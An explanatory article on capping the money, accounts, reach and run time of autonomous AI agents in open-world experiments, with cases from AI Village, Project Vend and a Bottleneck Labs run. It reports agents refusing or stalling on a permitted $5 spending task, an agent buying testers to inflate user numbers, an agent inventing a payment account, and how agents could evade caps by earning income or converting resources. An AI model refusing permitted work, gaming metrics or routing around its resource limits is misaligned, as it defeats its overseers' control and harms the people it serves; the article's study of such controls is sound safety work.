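# Limits on money, accounts and reach in experiments with autonomous AI agents

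## What experimental AI agents are given and why it is limited

An AI agent is a language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that acts through software tools instead of only answering questions. Researchers have begun to run agents among real people and businesses for days or months, letting them spend money, use accounts and write to strangers. They do this to study how the agents behave, not to get work done for a client. The person or organisation that sets up the run, supplies the resources and answers for what happens is the experimenter. Experimenters commonly keep an agent's starting resources small to limit the damage it can do.

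### A model, some tools and a loop

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Willison (2025) defines the term this way: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and images and produces text, so the program around it has to carry out any actions.

Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the loop that runs a project in which each agent operates an ordinary computer. A server sends the model a prompt containing its situation, its goal, its earlier notes and a list of tools for clicking at coordinates, typing text, running commands and sending messages. The model replies with its choice in a fixed format. The server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and sends it back in a new prompt. The cycle then repeats, and no step requires a person.

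A model can only work with a limited amount of text at a time (its context window), and hours of clicking would fill it. So after every 40 actions the server prompts the agent to write down whatever it will need later, and the next session starts from those notes. This method is crude and loses some information, but it lets one agent work for months on quite different goals.

For safety, an agent's tools matter more than the loop it runs in. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can't write to anyone, while one with a web browser can in principle use whatever the web offers a person, including shops, banks, job boards and mail services. Limits on such an agent mostly concern the money it can spend, the accounts it can log in with and the time it has to finish the job.

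### Why run agents outside a sandbox

Most testing of AI systems uses benchmarks, which are large sets of automatically graded tasks. Agent benchmarks usually run inside a sandbox, a closed environment from which the agent can't affect anything else. This is much safer than testing outside a sandbox, so there has to be a reason to leave it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives the reason that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. They can be too high because a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for, and because test questions leak into training data. They can be too low when an agent that could do the job runs into a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a badly made button, since nobody can step in to clear every obstacle across hundreds of tasks. Running hundreds of really demanding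 tasks would also be too expensive. A single experiment at Anthropic, in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler (a program that turns code into something a computer can run), cost about $20,000.

Kapoor and colleagues call their alternative an open-world evaluation: a long, messy task, usually in a real setting, which researchers judge by reading closely what the agent did instead of computing a score over many runs. It sits at the far end of a range that starts with single questions and answers and passes through open-ended chat, agent benchmarks that record only outcomes, and agent benchmarks with some reading of logs. (A log is the record of an agent's actions and of the reasoning it wrote out along the way.)

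They classify an evaluation along five dimensions:

1. Openness: whether the agent meets live users, services or platforms.
2. Complexity and duration: whether the task would take a person days or weeks, over many steps that depend on one another, or only minutes or hours.
3. Number of tasks: whether there is a single task, or few enough for close inspection, or a large suite.
4. Human intervention: whether people may step in when the agent hits an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
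5. Method of evaluation: whether the verdict rests mainly on in-depth reading of logs or on one aggregate number.

No single dimension determines whether Kapoor and colleagues count a project. They include *Claude Plays Pokémon*, in which an Anthropic model played a video game for weeks, even though the game is a sandbox. They leave out Anthropic's search for security holes in the Firefox browser, which took place in a real setting, because its main aim was to ship fixes. For the safety of an experiment, though, openness matters most. An agent confined to a Pokémon game can play badly for a month without harming anyone. An agent that deals with live services can cause third-party harm, meaning harm to people who are neither the experimenter nor willing participants.

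In return, researchers mainly learn how an agent copes with institutions. In CRUX #1, the first of a planned series by Kapoor and colleagues, an agent had to build a simple phone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy on purpose because they were interested in how the agent handled signing certificates, a privacy policy at a public address, compliance questionnaires and correspondence with reviewers. Runs like this also test the most an agent can do in favourable conditions, which is useful to know because abilities that now require help and a generous budget may soon be widespread. In the logs, researchers can also find shortcuts or made-up data that a pass mark would hide.

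Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, similarly argues in *My pitch for the AI Village* that an agent working in the open has to break a problem into pieces itself, which a benchmark has already done for it. The agent may also recruit people to help, as it could in real life but not in most tests. Kokotajlo grants that the knowledge gained might help AI developers go faster, and sees that as the main way the project could do net harm. A reader commented that success would probably inspire copycats with no interest in safety. This matters for limits because a copycat can reuse the set-up without them.

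Evidence from such runs is hard to interpret because nobody can repeat a run exactly, and chance differences between runs can exceed the differences between models. AI Village, the project's newsletter, describes events in the Village as existence proofs, which show that something can happen but not how often it would. A single agent getting past a limit by ordinary means is therefore enough to show that the limit does not reliably hold. Months without incident are much weaker evidence that a limit works, since another model, or the same model with different notes, might have acted differently.

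### The AI Village

The AI Village, the standing example of an open-world evaluation, has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. AI Digest, a project of the British non-profit Sage, operates it, and the public can watch live. Kokotajlo pitched the idea to Sage in August 2024. The Village opened with four models, which Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* lists as GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. They had computers, a group chat and one goal, which was to raise as much money for charity as they could, according to Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village*.

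The set-up has stayed much the same. Each agent has its own Linux computer with an internet connection and may install any software it likes. When it joins, it also gets a Google Workspace account, which includes the mail service Gmail, and an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The team posts an open-ended goal in the chat, usually on a Monday, and leaves the agents to work out what it involves. They have had to organise an event, reduce global poverty, build a popular daily puzzle game and run an experiment on human subjects, and in some weeks they choose their own goals. After the opening message, the team typically sends one to four steering messages a week. In the first months viewers could also write in the chat. The team closed it to them once the models could work without help, so that the agents' plans would more likely be their own.

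The original four agents ran for two hours a day. AI Digest's timeline records a rise to three hours on 18 July 2025 and to four on 22 October, and by the end of that year there were 11 agents. Kozobarich, an outside observer who followed the daily runs, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that 27 agents were running eight hours a day a little over a year after the launch. The total had risen from 8 agent-hours a day to 216. The experimenters decided on each increase as they found funding for more computing, which is different from an agent enlarging its own share.

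### The four parts of an endowment

Everything an agent has at the start makes up its endowment. It has four parts: money, credentials, channels of communication and run time.

Some experimental agents are given real money, and others are given none. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office, where it used real money to buy stock and sold to real customers. The first agents in the AI Village had no bank accounts, so the team chose charity as their opening goal instead of "make as much money as possible". A team member explained in the comments on *My pitch for the AI Village* that agents might leak their account details through the public livestream or their own notes. The worry was more that outsiders would get at the money than that the agents would misuse it.

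Credentials are the passwords, keys and accounts that let an agent act as an authorised user. For CRUX #1, the experimenters gave the agent Apple Developer, GitHub and Gmail accounts. Apple's rules require a person to set up the developer account, so the agent could not have created that one itself without breaking them.

Agents in the Village can reach people through Gmail, but they need the team's approval before emailing anyone who has not written to them first. An agent must submit the recipient and the content, and the team approves only messages that should be of substantial value to the recipient. When the team refuses, a prompt tells the agent not to send the message. The agent still has access to the mailbox, so the limit depends on it following the instruction.

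Run time is how long the loop keeps going. A later FAQ in the AI Village newsletter lists the hours as 9am to 5pm Pacific time on weekdays.

The experimenter usually also pays the inference cost of running the models, separately from any budget the agent holds. Binksmith put the Village's computing and infrastructure at roughly $10,000 a month when it ran just over 15 agents for four hours a day. On those figures, even an agent with no money to spend used something like $600 a month of computing and infrastructure, so its bank balance understates what it was given.

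### The claim and the doubt

Experimenters limit an agent's resources because they can't be sure it will behave well, and these limits don't depend on predicting its behaviour. After nine months of runs, the Village team wrote that it is very hard to have guarantees about how agents will behave. Good behaviour in a test is also weak reassurance because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, current models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may act differently.

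There is a strong case that an agent that starts with little can do little damage. To harm someone, an agent needs money to spend or lose, an account to act through, a way to reach the victim, and time. Without these, it can do little harm, whether it is malicious, confused or tricked by someone. The experimenter can estimate the most harm it could do beforehand, without understanding the model. The limits also reinforce one another, because most serious harm takes several resources at once. An agent with a mailbox, no money and two hours a day has to do any damage quickly and without spending money. Other safeguards can then prevent some of the remaining harm. In CRUX #1, the agent worked inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it isolated, the experimenters checked on it daily, and a person had to approve the app's public release.

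People outside research limit agents for the same reason. The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about* (2026) describes a New York dinner for tech founders and investors during which 14 of their agents met in a chatroom. The organiser, Dorothy Chang, was wary of what the agents might do together, so she capped the chat at 30 minutes and banned links.

Limiting what an agent starts with may not limit what it has later. Suppose the experimenter gives an agent an amount of money *M*, and the agent later takes in a further amount *Y*. Leaving credit aside, the most it can have spent by then is *M* + *Y*. If *Y* is zero, *M* is a true ceiling, and if *Y* is small compared with *M*, it is nearly one. But the experimenter sets only *M*, and *Y* depends on customers, donors and anyone else willing to pay. Similarly, the agent has the accounts and contacts it was given plus any it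 has since opened or made.

An agent can also convert one of the four resources into another. It can spend money on a mailing service, or turn one account into several. Each Village agent, for example, receives a Google account that also lets it sign in to many other websites. The experimenter controls run time, but Kokotajlo has proposed that agents hold bank accounts of a sort and buy more computing for themselves, which would let them convert money into run time too.

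His post ends with a fictional story in which the Village's agents build a following and use it to raise money for computing. Donations reach six figures a year and exceed the base funding, and 12 agents run around the clock where there had been four. The experimenters' own grant no longer determines how much the agents can do. Because the extra money is all donated, an experimenter who watches for stolen passwords or forbidden payments would find none. An agent that sells a product, asks for donations or persuades a stranger to help may be doing exactly what its goal required.

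## When limited resources limit harm, and when they do not

Whether a small starting budget keeps an agent harmless depends partly on arithmetic. The model below, which uses invented numbers and is not a result from the literature, illustrates what must be true of an experiment before "we only gave it $300" is a good reason to feel safe.

### A bound on harm

Suppose an agent holds several resources, such as dollars, messages it may send and hours of run time. Write *r*₁ for the amount it holds of one resource and *h*₁ for the greatest harm that a single unit of it can do, and so on for the others. The total harm *H* then satisfies

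*H* ≤ *r*₁*h*₁ + *r*₂*h*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*h*ₙ

Each *h* is a worst-case value. For money, it is the harm a dollar does when the agent spends it as harmfully as possible and can also use all its other resources. Most harmful acts use several resources at once, so the sum counts some harm more than once, which is acceptable because the sum is an upper bound. The experimenter chooses each *r* directly but has much less influence over *h*, which depends on how the agent behaves and whom it meets.

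An agent with $300 can send 300,000 emails through a mailing service that charges $0.001 per email. If each recipient spends ten seconds on the email, together they lose about 833 hours. At $20 an hour, that time is worth about $16,700, or some 56 times the budget. The emails need not be false or malicious to cause this harm. Many would in practice go unread, but the harm would still equal the budget if just under 2% of recipients spent ten seconds on theirs.

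Now suppose the mail provider allows only 100 messages a day. In a 30-day run the agent can send 3,000 emails, which cost $3 and take up about eight hours of strangers' time, worth about $167. The safeguard in this case is the provider's limit rather than the small budget. The limit cuts the possible harm by 99%, and the remaining $297 has no effect on the result. A tenfold increase in the budget would change nothing, because sending the original 300,000 emails at 100 a day would take more than eight years.

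### Four conditions

The endowment caps harm in this way only if four things are true:

1. Nothing comes in from outside.
2. No resource converts into another that nobody has capped.
3. The harm that one unit can do has an upper limit.
4. The effects end when the run ends.

Income undermines the bound most directly. An agent that starts with $300 and earns $50 a week will have had $2,900 to spend after a year. Without the provider's daily limit, and at the same $56 of harm per dollar, the ceiling on harm rises from about $16,700 to about $161,000. An agent can also gain resources other than money. For example, a stranger who lets it use an existing mailing list adds to its reach without a payment that would appear on a bank statement.

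An agent can get around a limit that looks strict on its own by converting other resources into the limited one. The agent with 100 messages a day still has $297. If it opens accounts with nine more providers that have the same rule, it can send 30,000 emails in the month instead of 3,000. If a conversion costs money, the experimenter can still bound the harm by valuing each dollar at the most harm it can buy. This doesn't work for free conversions, such as opening a free mail account, because the number of messages then depends on how many accounts the agent manages to open. That depends on its time and the providers' identity checks (their demands for proof of a real person or company), and very little on its budget.

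The figure of ten seconds per email applies only if the message does nothing worse than waste the recipient's time. A message could also contain somebody's password, a false accusation against a named person, or an invoice for something the recipient never ordered. If one recipient pays a mistaken bill for $5,000, that email does about 30 times as much harm as a month of nuisance under the daily limit. A single public post can also reach any number of readers. Limits on quantity therefore work well against harms that add up slowly, such as wasted time and small bad purchases, but badly against harm that a single act can do. To prevent that kind of harm, someone has to check the act itself, as the AI Village team does with emails to strangers.

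When an agent's effects outlast its run, the harm has to be calculated over the time the effects last rather than the time the agent runs. Shutting down a server doesn't recall an email, cancel a subscription, withdraw published code or change the mind of someone who has started to act on the agent's advice. Suppose an agent publishes a faulty program that costs its users a total of $100 a day. The harm during a 30-day run is at most $3,000, but it reaches $36,500 if nobody notices the fault for a year.

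An agent in a sandbox comes close to meeting all four conditions. Open-world evaluations are meant to have agents deal with live people and services, which makes each condition harder to meet.

### Starting amount, spending cap and holdings cap

"The agent has a $300 limit" can mean three different things, and people often confuse them. A starting amount is what the agent has on the first day. A spending cap limits how much it can pay out, in total or per period. A holdings cap limits how much it may own at any time, whatever it earns. The difference doesn't matter until the agent has income. If it begins with $300 and earns $50 a week for a year, the three limits permit quite different things:

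| What the $300 limit applies to | Most it can spend in the year | Most it can own at one time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | $2,900 | $2,900 |
| Total spending | $300 | $2,900 |
| Holdings | $2,900 | $300 |

The holdings cap is the easiest limit to misread because it doesn't limit total spending. The agent can stay under it all year and still spend $2,900 if it spends each week's income before the next payment arrives. The cap does limit the size of any single purchase and the amount a thief could take at once. The experimenter has to collect or turn away any money above the cap, and an agent close to it has a reason to spend money it might otherwise have kept. The cap also has to count more than cash, or the agent can keep its wealth in gift cards, prepaid credit or stock.

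A cap on total spending limits the harm in the email example, since that harm is proportional to the dollars paid out. But the agent can still build up savings, which can be spent if the experimenter later raises the cap or someone steals the password. A cap per period allows more total spending the longer the experiment runs. At $300 a month, an agent with enough income can spend $3,600 in a year. None of the three limits affects what an agent can do for free.

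### What the experimenter can lose and what others can lose

A budget reliably limits one kind of damage, the experimenter's own financial loss. If the agent pays from a prepaid account with $300 in it and no credit, the experimenter can lose at most $300 from that account. Inference costs extra, and a cloud service that bills at the end of the month can charge more than the experimenter planned, but the experimenter can arrange to cap both bills.

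A $300 budget can control the experimenter's spending well and still do almost nothing to protect third parties. In the email example, strangers lose time worth $16,700, and that loss doesn't appear in any account the experimenter looks at.

Liability law is supposed to discourage harm by making whoever causes it pay for it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed how this fails when a party is "judgment proof", meaning it can't pay in full what it legally owes. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses $30,000, the same as if the damage had been $30,000. The other $70,000 gives them no reason to be more careful.

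In the model, a possible injurer chooses a level of care, whose cost is *x*. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as care rises. An accident causes a loss *L*, and the injurer has assets *y*, which are less than *L*. The best level of care for everyone together is the one that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

An injurer who must pay for any accident, and who cares only about the average outcome, instead minimises

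*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*

For example, a precaution that costs $1,000 and makes a $100,000 accident 2 percentage points less likely prevents an expected loss of $2,000, so it is worth taking. But it saves the person with $30,000 only $600 in expected payments, so they skip it. Shavell proves that injurers take less care as their assets fall, and no care below some level of assets. Injurers with few assets also take up activities they should avoid. His example is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

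If injurers are liable only when they have been careless, they can escape liability entirely by taking proper care. Shavell finds the problem less severe under this rule than under one that makes them liable for any harm they cause. That ranking depends on his assumption that care takes effort but not money. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that it reverses when care costs money, which is the more natural assumption for an experimenter who pays staff to watch an agent.

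Experimenters give agents very little money as a precaution. This is compatible with Shavell's view that small assets are a cause of danger, because money is both a means of doing harm and something to lose. Cutting an agent's budget from $300 to $30 reduces its means of doing harm but doesn't change what the experimenter stands to lose, as long as the experimenter is liable for the harm with all of its own assets. One of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to a party that controls the injurer and has assets of its own, as the law does when it holds firms responsible for their employees. An experimenter is in much the same position as such a firm.

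So the theory is more useful for understanding experimenters than their agents. A well-funded laboratory has a lot to lose from a bad run, but a hobbyist who copies its set-up, or a company that exists only to hold the agent's account, has little to lose however much harm the agent does. Shavell (2005) examines two remedies meant for parties like these, minimum assets and compulsory insurance, in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

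The theory applies poorly to the agent. Liability deters someone who minds losing wealth, and there is no particular reason to think that a language model spending an experimenter's $300 responds to that threat as an owner would. The theory also doesn't account for harm spread thinly across many people. Each recipient in the email example loses time worth less than six cents, which is too little to sue over. Even a very rich experimenter would probably pay nothing, so a shortage of assets isn't why liability fails here. The provider's daily limit would protect those recipients better than the threat of a lawsuit.

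### Whether agents go after more

The condition that nothing comes in from outside is more of a worry if agents seek income. The classic argument that they will is from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is to acquire resources, because most goals are easier to reach with more of them.

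Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and tutors, so it adopts getting both as subgoals, although nobody mentioned either. Its goal gives weight only to chess, so it has no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks. Omohundro lists trade among the ways such a system would get resources from others, alongside manipulation, theft and worse. Of these, trade matters most when an agent is given limited resources, because an experimenter who has forbidden theft may well have allowed selling.

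In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference talk transcript, Omohundro warned that an intelligent system would treat barriers to rewriting itself as problems to work around. If he is right, an agent would treat a spending cap that blocked its goal the same way.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the argument in mathematical form. They divide the world into regions and let an agent assign its resources among them. The agent's options in a region depend on the resources it has put there. Extra resources can add options but never remove any, so having them is never a disadvantage, and they are valuable whenever the best plan includes a step that requires them.

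A "cheap lunch" is a plan that ties up some resources for a while, returns them all and produces something new. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate as much energy as went into making them. An agent loses nothing by carrying out such a plan if the plan uses only resources the agent had no other use for. Opening a free account is close to a cheap lunch for a research agent, because it takes a few minutes and gives the agent more options.

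The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that some intermediate goals are useful for so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His version of the claim, which he called instrumental convergence, is the best known. He disliked the word "drive", pointing out that people file their tax returns for good reasons without having a drive to do so. He also argued that even a modest goal can lead an agent to gather resources endlessly. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources to keep rechecking that it had made 32, if gathering them had no drawbacks.

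A modest research agent may have little reason to seek more resources. Bostrom says that agents without an easy way to acquire resources may often find it not worth investing what they have in getting more. An agent with 40 hours to get an app into a store gains little by using 20 of them to raise money. Omohundro's and Bostrom's agents have a very long future in which to benefit from an investment, while an experimental agent often has only days. It also isn't obvious that a language model working from its own notes pursues any goal as single-mindedly as Omohundro's chess robot does.

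The main objection to the general claim is that it fails once "most goals" is made precise. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Gallow uses decision theory to examine an agent with randomly chosen desires. He concludes that we should give no better than even odds to its making choices that promote its own survival or its acquisition of resources, because random selection doesn't favour desires that extra money would serve over desires that it would frustrate. This is convincing for a single choice but less so for a series, because an agent acquires resources to be better placed for later choices, which a model with only one choice leaves out.

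Others accept that agents will want resources but expect them to acquire these ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss the view, held by Waser among others, that intelligent systems will tend to become ethical because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. In their own model, agents trade only as long as trading gains them more than taking what they want. This disagreement hardly affects the limit on harm, because money an agent earns honestly also increases the harm it could do.

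The dispute over whether most goals lead agents to seek resources matters less for these experiments because experimenters choose the agent's goal. The first AI Village agents and the Project Vend shopkeeper had a reason to seek money because their assignment was to bring it in. An agent that has to submit a simple app has much less reason to look for income. Experimenters can judge this in advance by asking whether more money, accounts or helpers would make the agent more likely to succeed at its particular task.

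### Limits on resources among other controls

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides the ways to control a very capable AI into motivation selection, which shapes what the AI wants, and capability control, which restricts what it can do. Limits on money, accounts and reach fall under capability control. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, describes the main methods of capability control. Boxing minimizes the AI's contact with the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperating is in its interest. Stunting limits its abilities or the information it receives. Tripwires are hidden tests that trigger a shutdown if the AI crosses some boundary.

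A limited endowment combines features of several of these methods. Withholding accounts and checking emails before the agent sends them is a form of boxing, though the experimenter deliberately leaves some openings. A small budget or a short working day is closest to stunting, although it reduces what the agent can do, not its intelligence. A program that stops the run when the agent's balance passes a set amount works like a tripwire, except that the agent may well know about it.

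Bostrom also anticipated the main practical difficulty. An AI has to interact with the world to be useful, so it is hard to restrict one enough to make it safe without making it useless. Experimenters face the same trade-off on a smaller scale. An agent with $3 and no mailbox would be quite safe, but it couldn't run a shop or answer an app reviewer's questions, so the experimenter would learn nothing about how it does either.

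In other respects, a research agent is much easier to control than the AI Bostrom had in mind. According to a commentary on the book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the controls have to be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be impossible to constrain. An experimenter with a present-day agent can usually read the logs and tighten the limits the next day. Another concern in the reading group's summary is that boxing, stunting and tripwires only stall a superintelligence, without giving anyone a way to use it safely to the full, but stalling may be enough for an experiment that lasts 30 days.

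The same summary quotes a reviewer, Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had given too little attention to simply pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. This might not work against a superintelligence that has had time to prepare, but it is a good way to stop an agent running on the experimenter's own server. How much harm it prevents depends on how soon the experimenter sees a reason to do it. If the agent in the email example has no daily limit and sends all its messages in the first hour, pulling the plug that evening is too late to stop any of them.

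## Starting funds and spending caps

Writing "you have $300" into an agent's prompt doesn't block payments above that amount. A cap holds only if someone other than the agent can refuse a payment before the money moves. Who can do that depends on how the agent pays.

### Ways to pay and who can refuse

The simplest way to cap an agent's spending is a prepaid card. The experimenter loads it with money and gives the agent the card number, expiry date and security code. The agent types these into a shop's checkout page, and the shop's payment processor sends the request over a network such as Visa to the issuer, the company that provided the card. Before the shop completes the sale, the issuer compares the price with the remaining balance and approves or declines the payment, and nothing the agent writes can change that decision.

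A virtual card is a card number without a plastic card. Its issuer can apply further rules. For example, the issuer of a merchant-locked card declines purchases from all but one merchant, even if the card has money on it. The lock restricts the agent only if the experimenter chooses the merchant. An agent that can create its own cards can lock each one to any shop it wants to use, so the lock then only protects the account from thieves.

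An experimenter can also open a bank account and give the agent an API key, a password that lets a program send requests to the bank. Depending on what the key permits, the agent can look up the balance, create cards or send transfers. The bank can refuse a request if the key doesn't cover it or the account has too little money. The experimenter can withhold the website login so that the agent can't use it to change the account's settings or link the account to another service. A bank account is a looser cap than a prepaid card because some banks let a balance fall below zero.

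A cryptocurrency wallet needs no bank or card issuer. Whoever holds its private key, a long secret number, can sign a payment, and the network accepts any correctly signed payment that the balance covers. If the agent alone holds the key, normally nobody can refuse or reverse a payment. The experimenter can limit spending by using a wallet that requires two signatures and keeping one of the keys, or a wallet whose program enforces a daily limit. Anyone can pay into a wallet, so its balance may rise above what the experimenter put in.

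The newest method is a signed payment mandate, a digital record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one version. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code has to do all the checking, and no language model may. When no person is present at the purchase, the payment goes through these steps:

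1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate, which sets conditions such as a budget and the permitted means of payment. The user reads it on a screen that no language model controls, and signs or refuses.
2. The agent finds a product. The merchant sends it a signed statement of the goods and the price, and the agent signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase.
3. The credential provider, which holds the card or account details, compares the purchase with the user's conditions. If they don't match, it releases nothing the agent can pay with.
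4. The merchant checks that the purchase matches both its own offer and the user's conditions, and otherwise returns an error.
5. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment details are valid for this purchase before it processes the payment.

To stop an agent from using one approval for several purchases, the specification forbids it to present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. Because this rule applies to the agent itself, an experimenter who wants a mandate to cap total spending also needs the credential provider to keep count.

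| How the agent pays | Who can refuse | When |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid or virtual card | The card issuer | Before the shop completes the sale |
| Bank account with an API key | The bank | When the agent's request arrives |
| Wallet with one key, held by the agent | Normally nobody, if the balance is large enough | Never |
| Wallet with two keys | The person with the second key | Before the payment goes to the network |
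| AP2 mandate | The user, then the credential provider, merchant and processor | When the user signs, then at each purchase |

In late 2026, an experimenter can't yet expect an ordinary shop to accept AP2 mandates. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* dates version 0.2 to April 2026 and notes that the protocol doesn't move money, so payment still requires a card, bank transfer or cryptocurrency. That month, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, whose payments group has chairs from Mastercard and Visa. In July, *AP2*, a documentation page from the software vendor Lumar, described adoption as "early pilots" with a flat trend. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and networks still don't routinely share information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do.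 EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a way for them to do so. According to PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), any single protocol is unlikely to win.

Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, introduced in June 2026, is closer to what an experimenter needs. A business can issue credentials to its own agent, list permitted purchases and set spending limits that apply at the point of payment. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports a completed pilot in Singapore. The market is still small. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*, Mastercard's chief executive said on the third-quarter earnings call that agent payments were in their "early days".

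All of these methods check how much an agent pays, and some check whom it pays, but none check whether the purchase is sensible or honest.

### A day with $350

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour run in July 2026 in which an agent tried to grow GutCheck, a simple iPhone app already on sale in Apple's App Store. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The company gave it $250 in a checking account at Meow, an online banking service, and $100 on a virtual Visa card from AgentCard. The agent also had an email address and full control of a Mac mini. Its prompt was "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

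The agent found things to improve in the app but decided that finding users was a better use of its time. Bot detectors kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors hampered its attempts to buy ads from Apple and Meta. It then opened an account with TestFi, a service that recruits people to try apps, and ordered 50 iPhone testers for $99.50 to raise the user count. It also gave the testers an incentive to pay for the app, so it was using the company's money to buy customers.

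Paying for the campaign took several attempts. The agent used its API key to create a merchant-locked card at Meow, but a fault in Meow's system kept it from retrieving the security code. Its AgentCard session had expired, and it logged back in with the wrong email address, which led to an empty wallet. It then tried a direct bank transfer through Stripe, a payment company, but this required the login to the underlying bank account, and Bottleneck Labs had supplied only the API key. Finally, the agent emailed TestFi to ask how to pay by bank transfer.

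Only the missing login resembled a deliberate limit. The faulty card was an oversight, and Bottleneck Labs admits it hadn't tested adequately for the fault. None of these obstacles protected the money, and the agent's funds fell from $350 to $250.50 after it spent $99.50 on the campaign. Users rose from 61 to 66, and new revenue was zero. Even if all five new users came from the campaign, each cost $19.90. The agent spent only 28% of its money, so this run doesn't show what it would have done on reaching its cap.

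The headline loss was $447, $347.50 more than the agent paid out. The difference is very probably inference cost. Bottleneck Labs gave the agent unlimited tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies bill), and it used 320.7 million of them in prompts. At the OpenAI prices Willison quotes, those tokens would cost about $1,604 at the full rate of $5 per million, or about $160 if all of them qualified for the 90% discount on recently repeated text. An agent resends much of the same text at every step, so a bill of $347.50 is plausible. Bottleneck Labs also adds inference to cash spending when it calculates losses in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026).

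Bottleneck Labs set up this run, judged it and wrote the report, under a headline that the agent "Lied, Spammed, and Lost $447". The report's balances and user counts are more reliable than its explanations of the agent's behaviour. For example, a log can show that the agent changed the app's price six times in the last 12 hours, but the claim that it "panicked" is the company's interpretation. The run also shows only that an agent can spend its budget on inflating its results, not how often this happens.

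### A shop that could go bankrupt

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the office shop for about a month in 2025. Its prompt included a starting balance and a warning that it would go bankrupt if the balance went below $0. Anthropic replaced the starting amount with a placeholder in the published version of the prompt.

This rule gave the agent a reason to watch its money, but it couldn't block a payment. Andon Labs could have turned down an order the shop couldn't pay for, because it acted as the shop's wholesaler without telling the agent, and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails.

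Claudius lost money mostly through bad prices. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, other customers wanted metal cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Employees also talked it into discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. After one employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of customers were staff, Claudius announced an end to the discounts but was offering them again within days. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15.

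A spending cap is badly suited to limiting losses from selling stock too cheaply, because it counts what an agent pays for the stock but not what the agent sells it for. An agent that buys a cube for $100 uses the same $100 of its cap whether it sells the cube for $150 or gives it away.

For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up. If a customer had paid a stranger who owned an account by that name, the customer would have lost the money and the shop's balance wouldn't have changed.

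In the second phase, Anthropic moved the agent to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The agent could now see what each item had cost, and it had software for tracking customers and orders. It also had to research a price before quoting one, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. *Project Vend 2*, a summary of the second phase, adds that payment links let the agent collect a customer's money before ordering the goods. This reduces the risk to the shop's own funds.

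Anthropic also added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash to impose discipline. HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business* reports that Seymour Cash cut discounts by 80% and halved the number of free items, but refunds tripled and it approved lenient treatment of customers eight times as often as it refused it. A second agent with the authority to refuse is therefore a weaker check than a card issuer, because customers can persuade the second agent too.

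The shop became profitable, with sites in New York and London as well as a second machine in San Francisco, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic kept changing the set-up and did not clearly separate the phases, so we can't tell which change was responsible. A profitable shop can also buy stock out of its earnings, which makes the starting balance less important as a limit.

### Eleven agents and a $5 card

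Some agents won't spend money they are given. Martin Monperrus's group at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm gave eleven agents the details of a $5 prepaid card and told them to spend the money however they liked. *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart* reports that seven refused, one stalled and three donated the money to charity. Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues wrote the paper for SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, but the payments were real.

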